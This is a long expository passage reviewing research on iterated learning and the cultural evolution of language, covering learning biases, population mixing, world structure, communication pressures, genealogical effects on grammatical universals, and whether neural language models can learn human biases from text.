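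Dowman and colleagues found that how the prior ranked the languages mattered, but the strength of the bias often made no difference. Kirby describes results from the 2007 version of this work in which a fairly strong preference for regularity and a vanishingly small one led to the same distribution. Some preference had to exist, since learners with none did not favour regular languages. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes more generally that the strength of a constraint in learners may be unrelated to how strongly it shows across languages.

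As in real languages, the meanings that came up most often in the model were the most likely to be irregular. The ten most common English verbs, for example, all have irregular past tenses. Learners hear a common irregular form often enough to pick it up, but they may never hear a rare one, and will then guess the regular form. The bias in the model is the same for every meaning, so the differences between verbs come from how often people use them.

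Researchers have not settled whether people are closer to samplers or maximisers. A maximiser is more likely to end up with the teacher's language, which helps a speaker be understood. Smith and Kirby therefore argued in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure* that natural selection would favour maximisers, but Ferdinand and Zuidema doubt that this holds for every set of languages and priors.

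The evidence from people is ambiguous. In *An experiment in iterated function learning*, Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment in which participants predict the height of one bar from the width of another. Five of their eight chains settled on a rising line. Some participants hedged by following more than one rule, as samplers might, but they could also have been choosing among only the few rules they thought most likely. Ferdinand and Zuidema suggest that people may fall between the two strategies.

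### Why strong innate biases might not evolve

If the strength of a bias doesn't affect which language learners adopt, natural selection may not favor one strength over another. In the example with two signals, learners with priors of 0.51 and 0.98 adopt the same language whatever they hear. If genes set the prior, the stronger bias gives the second learner no advantage.

Bill Thompson, Kirby and Kenny Smith explored this in a model published in 2016. Smith (2018) describes its simplest version in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*. There are two types of language, and each learner has, say, 100 genes, each favouring one type or the other. The proportion of genes favouring type 1 is the learner's prior for it. Learners are maximisers who learn from the previous generation, and they are more likely to have children if more of their own generation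 share their language.

Kirby reports two runs, one that started with learners who could acquire only type 1 and one that started with learners who had no preference. In both, the language that the first learners heard had a slight majority of type 1, and by the end almost everyone spoke type 1 and had only a very weak innate bias towards it.

Early on, when people speak both types, some learners hear ambiguous evidence. A small bias towards the more common type helps them match their peers, so genes for it spread quickly. Once nearly everyone speaks type 1, learners hear clear evidence for it and gain nothing from a stronger bias. Mutation keeps producing genes of both kinds, so a strong bias decays without an advantage to preserve it. When the researchers removed culture from the model, so that each agent's genes alone determined its language, strong biases did evolve.

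Kirby concludes that any innate biases specific to language are probably weak if they evolved to help people communicate, and that strong constraints on language probably come from more general features of the mind.

### The nativist reply

Those who believe in strong innate constraints can point to evidence other than common patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* explains Chomsky's argument that adults know more about their language than they could have learned from what they heard as children. The amplification of weak biases does not answer this argument. The abstract of *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007) claims only to undermine "one of the arguments for strong innate constraints on language learning".

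Innate constraints do evolve in some other models. In one by Martin Nowak, Natalia Komarova and Partha Niyogi, natural selection favours learners who consider few enough languages for a population to agree on one, but enough that they can still learn a language spoken around them. Smith points out that the outcome depends on what natural selection rewards. In the 2016 model, people benefit from sharing a language, and a weak bias is enough to make that happen. If people benefit from learning quickly, a stronger bias may remain useful even when everyone would eventually learn the same language.

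Christiansen and Chater object that languages change too fast for genes to adapt to them. Nativists can also answer this objection, because rapid change makes genes for a specialised bias less likely to spread but does not rule them out. An earlier simulation by Chater and colleagues supported the objection, but in it a specialised bias hindered learners more than it helped them. Learners with a fairly strong bias needed 1.25 attempts on average to learn the form they favoured and five to learn the other, while unbiased learners needed two. In *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, de Boer and Thompson (2018) made the advantage and disadvantage equal and modelled populations of limited size. In a population of 500 whose language changed about every ten generations, a gene for a specialised bias was about a third as likely to take over as it would have been without cultural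 change. The gene was more likely to take over if a few biased learners could shift the language towards the form they favoured.

The argument for weak biases also applies only to biases that evolved because they helped people share a language. In *Innateness in Mind*, Carruthers discusses other proposed innate capacities, including some that people may share with other animals and the ability to represent what others think. If a bias about objects or minds was useful for some other reason, it could have become strong regardless of what happened in language. This matters for the premise about concepts because the patterns in text might look the same whether the bias was weak or strong.

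### Several teachers

Children learn from many people, but each learner in the original theorem has only one teacher. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) relaxed this assumption for samplers by drawing each utterance from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. The model had two languages, and speakers produced the wrong signal 5% of the time. The table shows what share of the population ended up speaking the language with the higher prior when half spoke it at the start.

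| Prior | One utterance | Two utterances | Three utterances | Five utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 54.8% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 82.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A learner who hears one utterance has only one teacher, so the result matches the prior. With three or more utterances, one language takes over almost completely, and the strength of the bias hardly matters. Hearing more therefore exaggerates the bias in this model, whereas hearing less exaggerated it among the maximisers in Dowman and colleagues' model.

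Learners give the majority more weight than its share of the data. If a learner hears two utterances typical of one language and one typical of the other, the evidence favours the first language by 19 to 1 (0.95 to 0.05), even though only two thirds of the utterances were typical of it. A small majority therefore grows from one generation to the next.

The outcome also depends on how many people speak each language at the start. With a prior of 0.6 and three utterances, the favoured language takes over only if about 45% or more of the population speaks it initially. Otherwise the other language takes over, and anyone inferring the bias from the outcome would get its direction wrong. In a larger model with 27 languages, Smith found that some languages with high or middling priors ended up rarer than languages with the lowest priors, so ranking languages by how common they are may not show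 even which ones learners favour more.

Ferdinand and Zuidema attribute the problem to learners using the wrong likelihoods. When a child hears speakers of different languages, the mixture does not follow the probabilities of any one language, so a child who assumes a single language will misread the evidence. In their simulations, two speakers per generation were enough to make samplers depart from the prior. Even when learners had no preference among the languages, some languages became more common than others because their signals overlapped to different degrees.

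Smith's learners had to settle on a single language even after hearing two, whereas real children can become bilingual or notice that different people talk differently. Smith suggests that the original theorem might hold again for learners who allow for the possibility that they are hearing more than one language.

### When the most stubborn learners win

People also differ in their biases. Ferdinand and Zuidema simulated groups of samplers with unequal priors and found that the outcome was the average of what each kind of learner would have produced separately. Maximisers followed no such simple rule. As learners shared more data, they chose more similar languages even though their priors stayed different, so people who talk alike may have different biases.

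Learners' average bias is a poor guide to the language they produce when some hold their biases more firmly than others. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains in which each learner heard ten sentences, noted how many followed a grammatical rule, and produced ten more. Half of the learners had a weak bias towards the rule and expected 67% of sentences to follow it. The other half had a strong bias against it and expected 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but only 27% of the sentences the chains produced followed the rule.

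This happened because the two groups responded differently to evidence. Under the model's assumptions, learners with the weak bias moved 77% of the way from their prior expectation to the proportion they heard, while learners with the strong bias moved only 48%. In the mixed chains, the weak-bias learners followed the rule in 36% of their sentences, far below the 67% they initially expected. The strong-bias learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%.

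A small minority of learners with a strong bias can have a large effect on the whole population. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about a rule and 5% had a very strong preference for it. On average, learners initially expected the rule to be followed about 52% of the time, but the population came to follow it almost 80% of the time. When the learners were maximisers, this rate approached 100%. A linguist studying that population would find a near-universal rule, although most of the learners had no initial preference for it.

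Navarro and colleagues tested the idea by asking 320 Americans and Australians who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election. Each participant received a randomly chosen recommendation from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. Of the Americans, 60% took the advice, while the Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend recommended.

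The researchers then built simulated chains from these answers, using each answer as the advice for the next person. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10% to 20% of a chain. In chains that were 90% Australian, Americans chose him 47% of the time, compared with 30% in all-American chains. The Australians differed from the Americans in knowledge rather than innate bias, but the experiment still shows how people who are swayed by evidence come to repeat the views of people who are not.

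Stubborn learners do not always shift the average, because those with opposite biases can cancel each other out. The effect of mixing learners can also be hard to predict. When Navarro and colleagues simulated category learning, mixing different learners barely changed how often similar items ended up in the same category, but it made categories of unequal size much more common than the average of the separate groups would suggest. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) describes the consequences of mixed biases in real communities as an open question.

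### What a network could miss

In two hypothetical communities of maximisers, each learner hears one signal that is 60% reliable. The prior for language 1 is 0.61 in the first community and 0.99 in the second. Everyone in both communities speaks language 1, because a signal for language 2 multiplies the odds in its favour by only 1.5, which is too little to overcome either prior. Transcripts of their speech would therefore have the same statistics. But two signals for language 2 in a row would persuade a learner from the first community, whereas a learner from the second would need twelve. A network trained on the transcripts could learn that people favour language 1, but not how strong that preference is.

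A language model trained on human text could similarly learn the direction of many human biases while misjudging how readily people give them up. It might keep a pattern that people would abandon after a few counterexamples, or abandon one that people would keep. This is an inference from the mathematics, and none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would be to train networks on languages produced by learners with known priors, then compare how much contrary evidence the networks and the learners need before abandoning a pattern.

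Real text contains more than the end result of this process. People write about mistakes they have corrected, argue over what to call things, and take up new words or refuse to. Their reactions to exceptions are some evidence of how strong their biases are. This evidence is probably scarcest for biases that nearly everyone shares, because people seldom meet cases that would test them and have little reason to write about them.

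## What languages owe to the world, to communication and to history

A pattern in languages is evidence of a learning bias only if the bias helped to produce it. Most of the models described so far leave out other possible causes. The kind of world the learners live in has no effect on them, they rarely need to tell each other anything, and the mathematics describes the long run, when the first language no longer matters. Structure that comes from the world, communication or history could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a learning bias.

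### When the world favours a language

The theorem that chains of samplers end up at the prior allows for a world that people talk about. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, a learner sees objects or events, *x*, and hears utterances about them, *y*. But Griffiths and Kalish assume that the events alone give the learner no information about which language people speak, so *p(h | x)* equals *p(h)*.

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. In their version, each language comes with expectations about which events are likely. A language with one word for small squares and another for large ones, for instance, suits a world where squares come in two distinct sizes. A learner who has seen many such squares will favour that language before hearing a word of it. In symbols,

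$$p(h \mid x) \propto p(x \mid h)\,p(h)$$

The learner then takes the utterances into account:

$$p(h \mid x, y) \propto p(y \mid x, h)\,p(h \mid x)$$

In the second formula, *p(h | x)* stands where the prior stood in the original model. The world produces events with probabilities *Q(x)*, whatever language people speak. If every learner sees a representative sample of events, *p(h | x)* will be about the same for all of them, and the chain will behave as if this were everyone's prior. The same cancellation as in the original proof then gives a stationary distribution of approximately

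$$\pi(h) \approx \sum_{x} p(h \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

This is what learners expect, on average, once they have seen the world but before they have heard anyone describe it.

Suppose that learners give a prior of 0.7 to a language that names sizes and 0.3 to one that names shades. Suppose also that what each learner sees is four times as probable under the expectations that go with the shade language as under those that go with the size language. Multiplying each prior by this relative probability gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for sizes and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for shades, so the size language settles at 0.7/1.9, or 37% of chains. If each learner sees twice as many things of the same kind, the ratio rises from four to sixteen and the share falls to 13%. Someone who judged the learners' bias by counting languages would conclude that they favour naming shades, even though their prior favours sizes.

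In the original theorem, more data only slowed the chain's convergence to the prior. Here, seeing more of the world changes what the chain converges to. If learners see nothing of the world, the chain still converges to the prior.

Perfors and Navarro call the requirement of a representative sample relatively weak. It is more demanding when learners see few events, because chance differences between their samples could then give them quite different expectations. Counting knowledge of the world as part of the prior would not make the original theorem apply, because the proof requires all learners to have the same prior, so they would all have to have seen exactly the same things.

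Whether real learners expect language to fit the world is an open question. Perfors and Navarro find it plausible for word meanings, because children see many objects and events before they learn any words. They find it less obvious for grammar. The expectation is itself an inductive bias, and a learner without it would behave as Griffiths and Kalish describe. But the bias is very general and favours neither size nor shade, so the choice between them depends on the world.

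To test the idea on people, Perfors and Navarro used 36 squares in six sizes and six shades of grey. In the control condition, both sizes and shades were evenly spaced. In the size condition, the squares were 10, 15, 20, 50, 55 or 60 units wide, which left a large gap in the middle. In the colour condition, a similar gap separated the dark squares from the light ones. The first language in each chain had 36 random three-letter words, one for each square. Each participant trained on half of the squares and then named all of them, and those names became the language for the next person.

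The number of words fell sharply in every chain, as it usually does when nothing prevents it. What the remaining words meant depended on the squares. Perfors and Navarro scored how well the final languages matched a division into small and large or into dark and light, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. In the size condition, the languages scored 0.70 for the division by size and 0.08 for the division by shade. In the colour condition, they scored 0.70 for shade and 0.07 for size. The control languages scored close to zero on both.

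Each condition had only two chains of 20 people, and Perfors and Navarro describe the results as somewhat preliminary. If the gaps had no effect and each chain were equally likely to favour size or shade, all four chains with a gap would still match their squares one time in sixteen. The high scores make luck less likely than that, although the effect was weaker in one of the two colour chains. The journal version, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014), reaches the same conclusion, with a slightly more cautious title.

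Earlier chain experiments did not vary the world in this way. All participants saw the same things about equally often, so any influence of the world would have been easy to miss. The experiments still provide evidence for learners' biases, but they could not show that biases were the only influence.

### Simple languages and useful ones

When people only had to learn an artificial language and pass it on, it lost most of its words. Compositional languages developed when researchers removed duplicate names. In 2015, Simon Kirby and colleagues replaced this artificial rule by having people use the language to communicate.

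In an experiment Kirby describes, two people in each generation learned the same language and then played a game over linked computers. The players took turns sending a word for a scene, which the other had to pick out from several. The scenes showed three shapes, each in four textures. The words that one player had last used became the language for the next pair. Over the generations the languages became compositional, with, for example, the beginning of a word standing for the shape and the ending for the texture.

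The researchers also had some pairs play together for the whole experiment, without bringing in new learners. These pairs already had a different word for every scene, so they could communicate well enough, and their languages changed little. Such a language is *holistic*, meaning that its words are unrelated to each other and a newcomer has to memorise them all.

Kirby explains compositional languages as a compromise between learning, which favours languages with short descriptions, and communication, which favours languages that distinguish between meanings. A language with one word for everything has the shortest description, a holistic language has the longest, and a compositional language is in between.

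Communication complicates any attempt to infer learners' biases from their languages. Suppose that learners gave a combined prior of 0.80 to languages with one word for everything, 0.15 to compositional languages and 0.05 to holistic ones. If communication ruled out the first group and learners assumed this, a chain of samplers would use compositional languages 75% of the time, since 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. A linguist could correctly infer that learners favour compositional languages over holistic ones, but would find none of the languages to which learners gave the highest prior.

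Smith reports that the same trade-off appears in words for relatives, colours and numbers, which form systems that are among the simplest possible for the amount they let people communicate. The information bottleneck account of word meanings states this idea mathematically. The simulations in *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* extend it to how languages build many signals from a few reusable elements. In these simulations, such languages developed faster when learners could learn from other learners, rather than only from more experienced speakers. The structure of a community can therefore affect how far its language has developed at a given time, even if everyone has the same biases.

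Later work has made the separate roles of learning and communication less clear. Smith cites a larger replication by Clay Beckner and colleagues of the finding that compositional languages develop when a language has to be both learnable and expressive. But Raviv and colleagues found compositional languages in groups that had no new generations. One explanation is that people also learn while they communicate. In simulations by Kirby and colleagues, communication alone produced compositional languages if agents had seen little of the language beforehand, or if only their last few exchanges influenced them.

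Learners also seem to bring communicative preferences with them. Maryia Fedzechkina and colleagues found that people learning an artificial language may change it to make it more efficient, for example by marking a noun's role only where the sentence would otherwise be ambiguous. If this tendency is general, some of what looks like an effect of communication is a learning bias. Smith leaves open where such a bias would come from.

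### Patterns that languages share by descent

Related languages are often alike simply because they inherited the same features. If a hundred languages all inherited prepositions and verb-before-object order from a common ancestor, they count as a hundred examples of the combination in a survey but provide only one independent piece of evidence that the features belong together.

About 1,268 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages belong to the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island. If the ancestor of these languages had a feature and its descendants kept it, that feature would appear in nearly a fifth of all languages, whether or not learners favoured it.

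Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023), in *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, measured how much of grammar depends on descent. Their database, Grambank, records up to 195 grammatical features for more than 2,400 languages. On average, ancestry explained about 72% of the variation in a feature, and geographical location about 3%. Ancestry explained almost none of the variation in some features, but 98% of the variation in whether a language normally puts the verb last. Skirgård and colleagues warn that ancestry and location are hard to separate, because languages split as their speakers spread out, and because the family tree they used was partly based on location.

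One would expect ancestry to have such a strong influence if many features have not yet reached their long-run distribution. Today's languages may therefore reflect which families expanded as much as what learners prefer.

Skirgård and colleagues also tested whether a few underlying dimensions could account for the differences among grammars, as one would expect if a few innate settings controlled many features. The best set had 19 dimensions and explained only 49% of the variation. They conclude that grammars are neither tightly constrained nor entirely free to vary.

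The best-known claims about grammatical universals concern word order. In 1963 the linguist Joseph Greenberg observed that languages with subject-object-verb order nearly always have postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun. Dunn, Greenhill and colleagues (2011), in *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals*, tested claims of this kind within four families: Austronesian, Indo-European, Bantu and Uto-Aztecan. Using family trees based on vocabulary, they compared two models of how each pair of word-order features had changed. In the first model, the two features changed independently, while in the second, a change in one feature affected the chance that the other would change.

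Dunn and colleagues examined eight features in 301 languages from four families. Most of the strong links they found between features occurred in only one family, and none occurred in all four. The order of verb and object was linked to the use of prepositions or postpositions in both Austronesian and Indo-European, but changes in Austronesian led towards a single combination, while those in Indo-European led towards two. The researchers concluded that a language's structure depends mainly on its line of descent, and that the language's current state limits what it can become.

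The failure to find a link in a family is only limited evidence that none exists. In Bantu, four of the eight features did not vary at all, so they could not have shown a link, and the Uto-Aztecan sample had only 26 languages. The analysis could have missed a real but modest tendency in either family.

A much larger study has since supported some of Greenberg's claims. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) used Grambank to test 191 proposed universals, typically with data from more than 1,600 languages each. When they treated every language as independent, 174 of the universals had statistical support. When they accounted for ancestry and location, only 89 did. For 60 of these, there was also evidence that the linked features had tended to change together as languages evolved.

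The results depended heavily on the type of universal.

| Type of universal | Number tested | Supported in both analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a rarer category implies a more common one, as when a language with a special form for two things also has a plural | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order: one word order implies another | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order: a word order goes with some other part of grammar | 72 | 8 (11%) |
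| Other | 24 | 4 (17%) |

For the two best-supported types, languages changed towards the predicted combinations more often than away from them. This happened repeatedly in different families and parts of the world, so inheritance from a common ancestor cannot explain it. The pattern counts against the strong claim that links between features are specific to each family, although the strength of the links may still vary between families, as Dunn and colleagues would expect.

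Verkerk and colleagues say their analysis cannot settle what makes languages converge. They describe several possible explanations for the link between verbs and prepositions. One is a bias in how people process language, which may be easier when the most important word always comes on the same side of its phrase. Another is that prepositions often develop from verbs. A word meaning "give" can come to mean "for", so that "give John" turns into "for John". The new word keeps the verb's position, so it becomes a preposition if verbs come before their objects and a postposition if they come after. The two orders would then match even if no learner had ever preferred matching orders.

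The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, where several of the researchers work, describes language as a long-running record of how minds have solved recurring problems of communication, categorisation and coordination. This fairly describes the 60 universals, but a solution depends on the problem as well as on the mind. Finding out how much the mind contributed would require other evidence, such as experiments in which people learn artificial languages with and without a given universal.

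### Ideas that nobody would have guessed

Culture also accumulates knowledge, as people build on earlier generations' discoveries and end up with tools and ideas that none of them could have come up with alone. Much of this knowledge is in text, and some of it conflicts with intuition. A community's writing might therefore contain many concepts that its members find unnatural.

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, studied how far a community can move away from its intuitions. Participants adjusted the width and length of arrowheads for a virtual hunt. Each saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, reconstructed it from memory, tested four variations on it, and submitted a final design. Scores rose smoothly to a single peak of 1,000 points, so the best design should have been easy to find.

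The task had four versions, each with a different best design and 25 chains of ten people. Another 250 people only reproduced the arrowheads, without scores, which gave an estimate of the design people found most natural. Participants averaged 950 points when the best design was close to this estimate and 856 when it was furthest away. More generations would probably not have helped, since performance stopped improving after the third.

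In Thompson and Griffiths's model, the chain ends at a compromise. If μ is the prototype and θ* is the best design, the average design in the long run is

$$\mu + \beta(\theta^{*} - \mu), \qquad \beta = \frac{g}{g + \lambda}$$

Here one person's experimenting moves the design a share *g* of the remaining distance to the best design, and the next person's memory moves it a share λ of the distance back to the prototype. In the experiment, β was about a third for both width and length, so the participants' designs moved about a third of the way from the prototype to the best design. The pull of memory was therefore about twice as strong as the effect of experimenting.

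The prototype was near the middle of the range of possible designs, so it may partly reflect a habit of setting sliders near the centre when unsure. This would still be a bias in the model's sense, but not one specific to arrowheads. Thompson and Griffiths also stress that they measured one group, recruited online in the United States, and that other populations may have different biases.

The formula implies that biases matter less when people pass on information more accurately. If λ fell to a tenth of its value, with *g* unchanged, β would rise from a third to about five sixths. A drawing experiment that Kirby describes shows the same effect. Abstract pictures became simpler from one person to the next when people redrew them from memory, but stayed as complex as before when people could look at the original while copying it.

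A reader who forgets a written proof or recipe can look it up, so written ideas do not have to fit people's intuitions as closely as ideas that survive only in memory. This is an inference from the model, since neither experiment involved written language. If it is right, the text that language models learn from is a worse guide to human biases than the speech of a community without writing. Children still have to learn the vocabulary and grammar of everyday speech mostly by listening, so those parts of language should reflect biases more closely than the ideas recorded in books do.

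### What agreement between a network and people would mean

All this makes similar behaviour weaker evidence of shared biases. In the experiment with a gap between small and large squares, almost any method of sorting by size would have found the gap, so a network could divide the squares as people did without inheriting anything from them. If a category stands out clearly enough in the world, learners with very different biases can all arrive at it, and their agreement is little evidence of how any of them would generalise in a less obvious case.

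A defender of the inheritance argument can reply that people choose which parts of the world to name. Emeralds are grue as well as green, and any collection of objects can be grouped in countless ways that nobody has a word for. A network trained only on text never sees the objects themselves, but learns about the groupings that people have found worth mentioning. Silvey (2014), in *The communicative emergence and cultural evolution of word meanings*, similarly argues that word meanings are conventions and do not follow directly from structure that people perceive in the world.

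Some evidence from grammar supports the reply. Verkerk and colleagues suggest that hierarchical universals may be so common because languages tend to mark whatever matters most to people. Spanish, for example, puts the word "a" before a direct object that refers to a particular person, but usually not before one that refers to a thing. The difference between people and things exists in the world, but so do many others that no grammar marks. A network that learned this rule would have learned something about what humans find important.

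The reply shows that text is a human selection of facts about the world, but not that the selection comes from learning biases. Names for edible and poisonous fish, like the word for water, may only reflect what people need. A creature with the same diet would need these words too, even if it learned quite differently. To find a learning bias in a vocabulary, one has to look for distinctions that neither the surroundings nor the needs of its speakers explain.

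Mistakes can also help show whether a network inherited a bias from people or learned it from the world. In Thompson and Griffiths's hardest task, people settled on arrowheads that were too close to their prototype, although better ones were available. A network trained only on the scores would not be expected to stop there. If a network trained on people's descriptions of arrowheads made the same mistake with a new tool, the world could not explain the agreement, and it would be much more likely that the network had inherited the mistake from people.

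## Why language is easier to learn for those who share its makers' biases

The third premise of the inheritance argument is that a network without human biases can learn them from text. Cultural evolution gives a reason to expect this to be difficult. If languages have evolved to suit human learners, then children learn them easily partly because they already have human biases, which the network lacks.

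### Guessing what other people would guess

Chater and Christiansen (2010), in *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, divide learning problems into two kinds. In *N-induction*, the learner tries to find out how the natural world works. Whether a child learning to catch a ball succeeds depends on the laws of physics, regardless of what other people believe. In *C-induction*, the learner tries to coordinate with other people. Nodding means "yes" in northern Europe but "no" in Greece, and in Sri Lanka people shake their heads to agree. None of these conventions is more correct than the others, so a child only has to find out which one the people nearby use. Most of what children learn involves both kinds of induction.

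C-induction is much easier when the learners think alike. If a natural process has produced the numbers 1, 2, 3, it might continue with 4, turn back to 2, stay at 3 or go on to 5 and 8, and three numbers are too few to tell which. But if the task is to continue the sequence as other people would, almost anyone can succeed immediately with 4, 5, 6. The economist Thomas Schelling found something similar when he asked people to pick a time and place to meet someone in New York without consulting that person. Many chose noon at Grand Central Station.

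Chater and Christiansen regard learning a language as C-induction. Earlier learners also heard only part of their language, and filled the gaps in ways that came naturally to them. A child with the same biases will fill the gaps in the same way, and will usually be right because the earlier learners' guesses became the language. The biases need not be a good guide to anything else, as long as people share them. In Chater, Christiansen and colleagues (2009), *Cultural Evolution of Language*, Chater says that a child generalises correctly by generalising as other learners do.

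Sharing the makers' biases helps learners only as far as the language fits those biases. English-speaking children who say "goed" are making a natural guess, but it is wrong because "went" is used often enough to survive as an exception.

### Pronouns as a case study

Chater and Christiansen apply the idea to the pronoun rules that defenders of universal grammar consider arbitrary. In "That John enjoyed himself amazed him", the last word can refer to John, but "himself" would be wrong in its place. They draw on the linguist William O'Grady's suggestion that listeners connect words at the first opportunity. The listener connects "himself" to John as soon as they hear it. This completes the phrase "that John enjoyed himself", which the listener then treats as a unit, so John is no longer available for a second "himself" to refer to.

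Some uses of reflexive pronouns depend on knowledge of the world. A commentator can say that a golfer "found himself in a deep bunker" when only his ball is there. Listeners understand this because they know that each player has one ball, a fact that a rule of syntax would be unlikely to include.

Chater and Christiansen do not commit to one explanation of the pronoun rules and admit that their account is incomplete. But if pressures like these did shape the rules, children have a great advantage in learning them, because they process sentences and interpret speakers much as the people who shaped the rules did. Chater and Christiansen add that the same rules would be extraordinarily hard to learn if they came from the language of intelligent aliens.

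A language model has the goal of C-induction, because it is trained to predict what people wrote, but it lacks the shared biases that make C-induction easy. For example, most current models are *transformers*, networks that can directly access any earlier word in their input, so they have less need than a human listener to connect words early and move on. They have to learn the effects of this human habit as a fact about the world, much as a child learns how balls move.

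The first and third premises are in tension. When languages fit human learners more closely, a text can reveal more about those learners, but an outsider also has to learn more things that a person would simply guess.

### What the outsider has to find out

English speakers turn "The dog can swim" into a question by saying "Can the dog swim?" A learner who had heard only simple questions like this might conclude that the helping verb of the main clause moves to the front, or equally that whichever helping verb comes first does. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will win". Moving the main clause's helping verb gives "Will the dog that can swim win?", while moving the first helping verb gives "Can the dog that swim will win?"

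Yang (2025) reports in *Do Neural Language Models Learn Like Children?* that questions that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.2% of the speech addressed to children. Even so, children consistently follow the main-clause rule from about age four and a half.

Suppose one person starts out giving the main-clause rule a probability of 0.99, an outsider gives it 0.01, and both consider only one other rule. Simple questions are equally probable under both rules, so hearing more of them doesn't help the outsider choose. Suppose each question that separates the rules is nine times as probable under the main-clause rule as under the other, which allows for occasional slips by speakers. The outsider's odds in favour of the main-clause rule start at 1 to 99, and each separating question multiplies them by nine. The probability rises to 45% after two such questions and 88% after three, and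 after five it passes the 99% that the first person started with.

More generally, the number of separating cases that the outsider needs is

$$n = \frac{\log(O_1/O_0)}{\log r}$$

rounded up, where *O₀* is the odds the outsider starts with, *O₁* is the odds it has to reach, and *r* is how many times more probable each case is under the rule that people prefer.

The number of separating questions an outsider needs grows only logarithmically as their prior gets worse. An outsider who gave the main-clause rule only one chance in a million would need nine such questions instead of five. The rarity of these questions matters far more. If one sentence in 1,000 separates the rules, an outsider who needs five will hear them in about 5,000 sentences. If one in ten million does, it will take about 50 million sentences, and if none does, the outsider will never find out which rule people prefer.

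Rarely heard forms should match learners' expectations best, so an outsider may find the least evidence about the parts of a language that most closely reflect its speakers' biases.

### How much language children and models receive

Yang cites estimates that children hear between 2 million and 60 million words by the age of five. Modern language models train on tens of trillions, according to *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026). A child at the top of Yang's range hears about 12 million words a year and would need more than 800,000 years to hear ten trillion.

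With that much text, a network can make up for missing biases. If sentences average five words, the 50 million sentences in the example come to 250 million words. That is about four times what the most talked-to child hears by age five, but only 1/40,000 of ten trillion words.

The comparison between models and children probably exaggerates the disadvantage of lacking human biases. Models learn many languages from their training text, along with programming and a great many facts, and developers do not limit that text to the minimum needed to learn grammar. Children can also see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak. Some of the difference may therefore come from this extra evidence rather than from children's biases.

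A fairer test trains networks on about as much language as a child hears. Yang trained small transformers on 10 million to 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple written English, then tested them on five kinds of grammatical rule for which children hear little or no direct evidence. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the network was correct if it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would give 50%.

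| Rule | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy said the girl likes herself | The boy said the girl likes himself | 55.6% | 72.1% |
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? | 59.2% | 58.5% |
| Limits on moving question words | What did she claim that he likes? | What did she make the claim that he likes? | 70.3% | 79.1% |
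| "One" in place of a noun phrase | She ate a slice of cake and he ate another one | She ate a slice of cake and he ate another one of cake | 47.1% | 56.9% |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna go? | Who do you wanna go? | 64.0% | 90.3% |

Reflexive pronouns allow the most direct comparison with children. Children begin to interpret them better than chance only after about age four, and the networks trained on 10 million words were at a similar stage. By six, children are almost as accurate as adults, but the networks still got more than a quarter of the items wrong after 100 million words, roughly twice as many as a child has heard by that age.

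The results on questions are worse than the worked example suggests. About 0.2% of the training sentences were complex questions of the kind that distinguish the two rules. Assuming ten words per sentence, the smallest training set would have contained about 2,000 of them, but including such sentences did not reliably improve the results. An ideal outsider would have identified the right rule after a handful. The networks may therefore lack more than the right prior, and perhaps they do not learn these patterns by choosing between two rules.

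### Giving a network a prior first

If missing biases make networks slow learners, a network given suitable biases in advance should learn faster. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested this idea with *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one A, then one or more Cs, then F or B" allows ACB and ACCCF. McCoy and Griffiths wrote a Bayesian model that builds such rules from a few basic operations, such as repetition, and gives simpler rules a higher prior probability.

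To transfer this prior to a network, they used *meta-learning*, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones more easily. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some strings from the language and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights (the numbers that training changes) so that a copy trained the same way would learn the language better. The resulting network could learn many different languages quickly.

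McCoy and Griffiths tested the network with the distilled prior on 56 formal languages that an earlier Bayesian learner had attempted. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well, while an ordinary network with the same design needed about ten times as many. The network with the distilled prior took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

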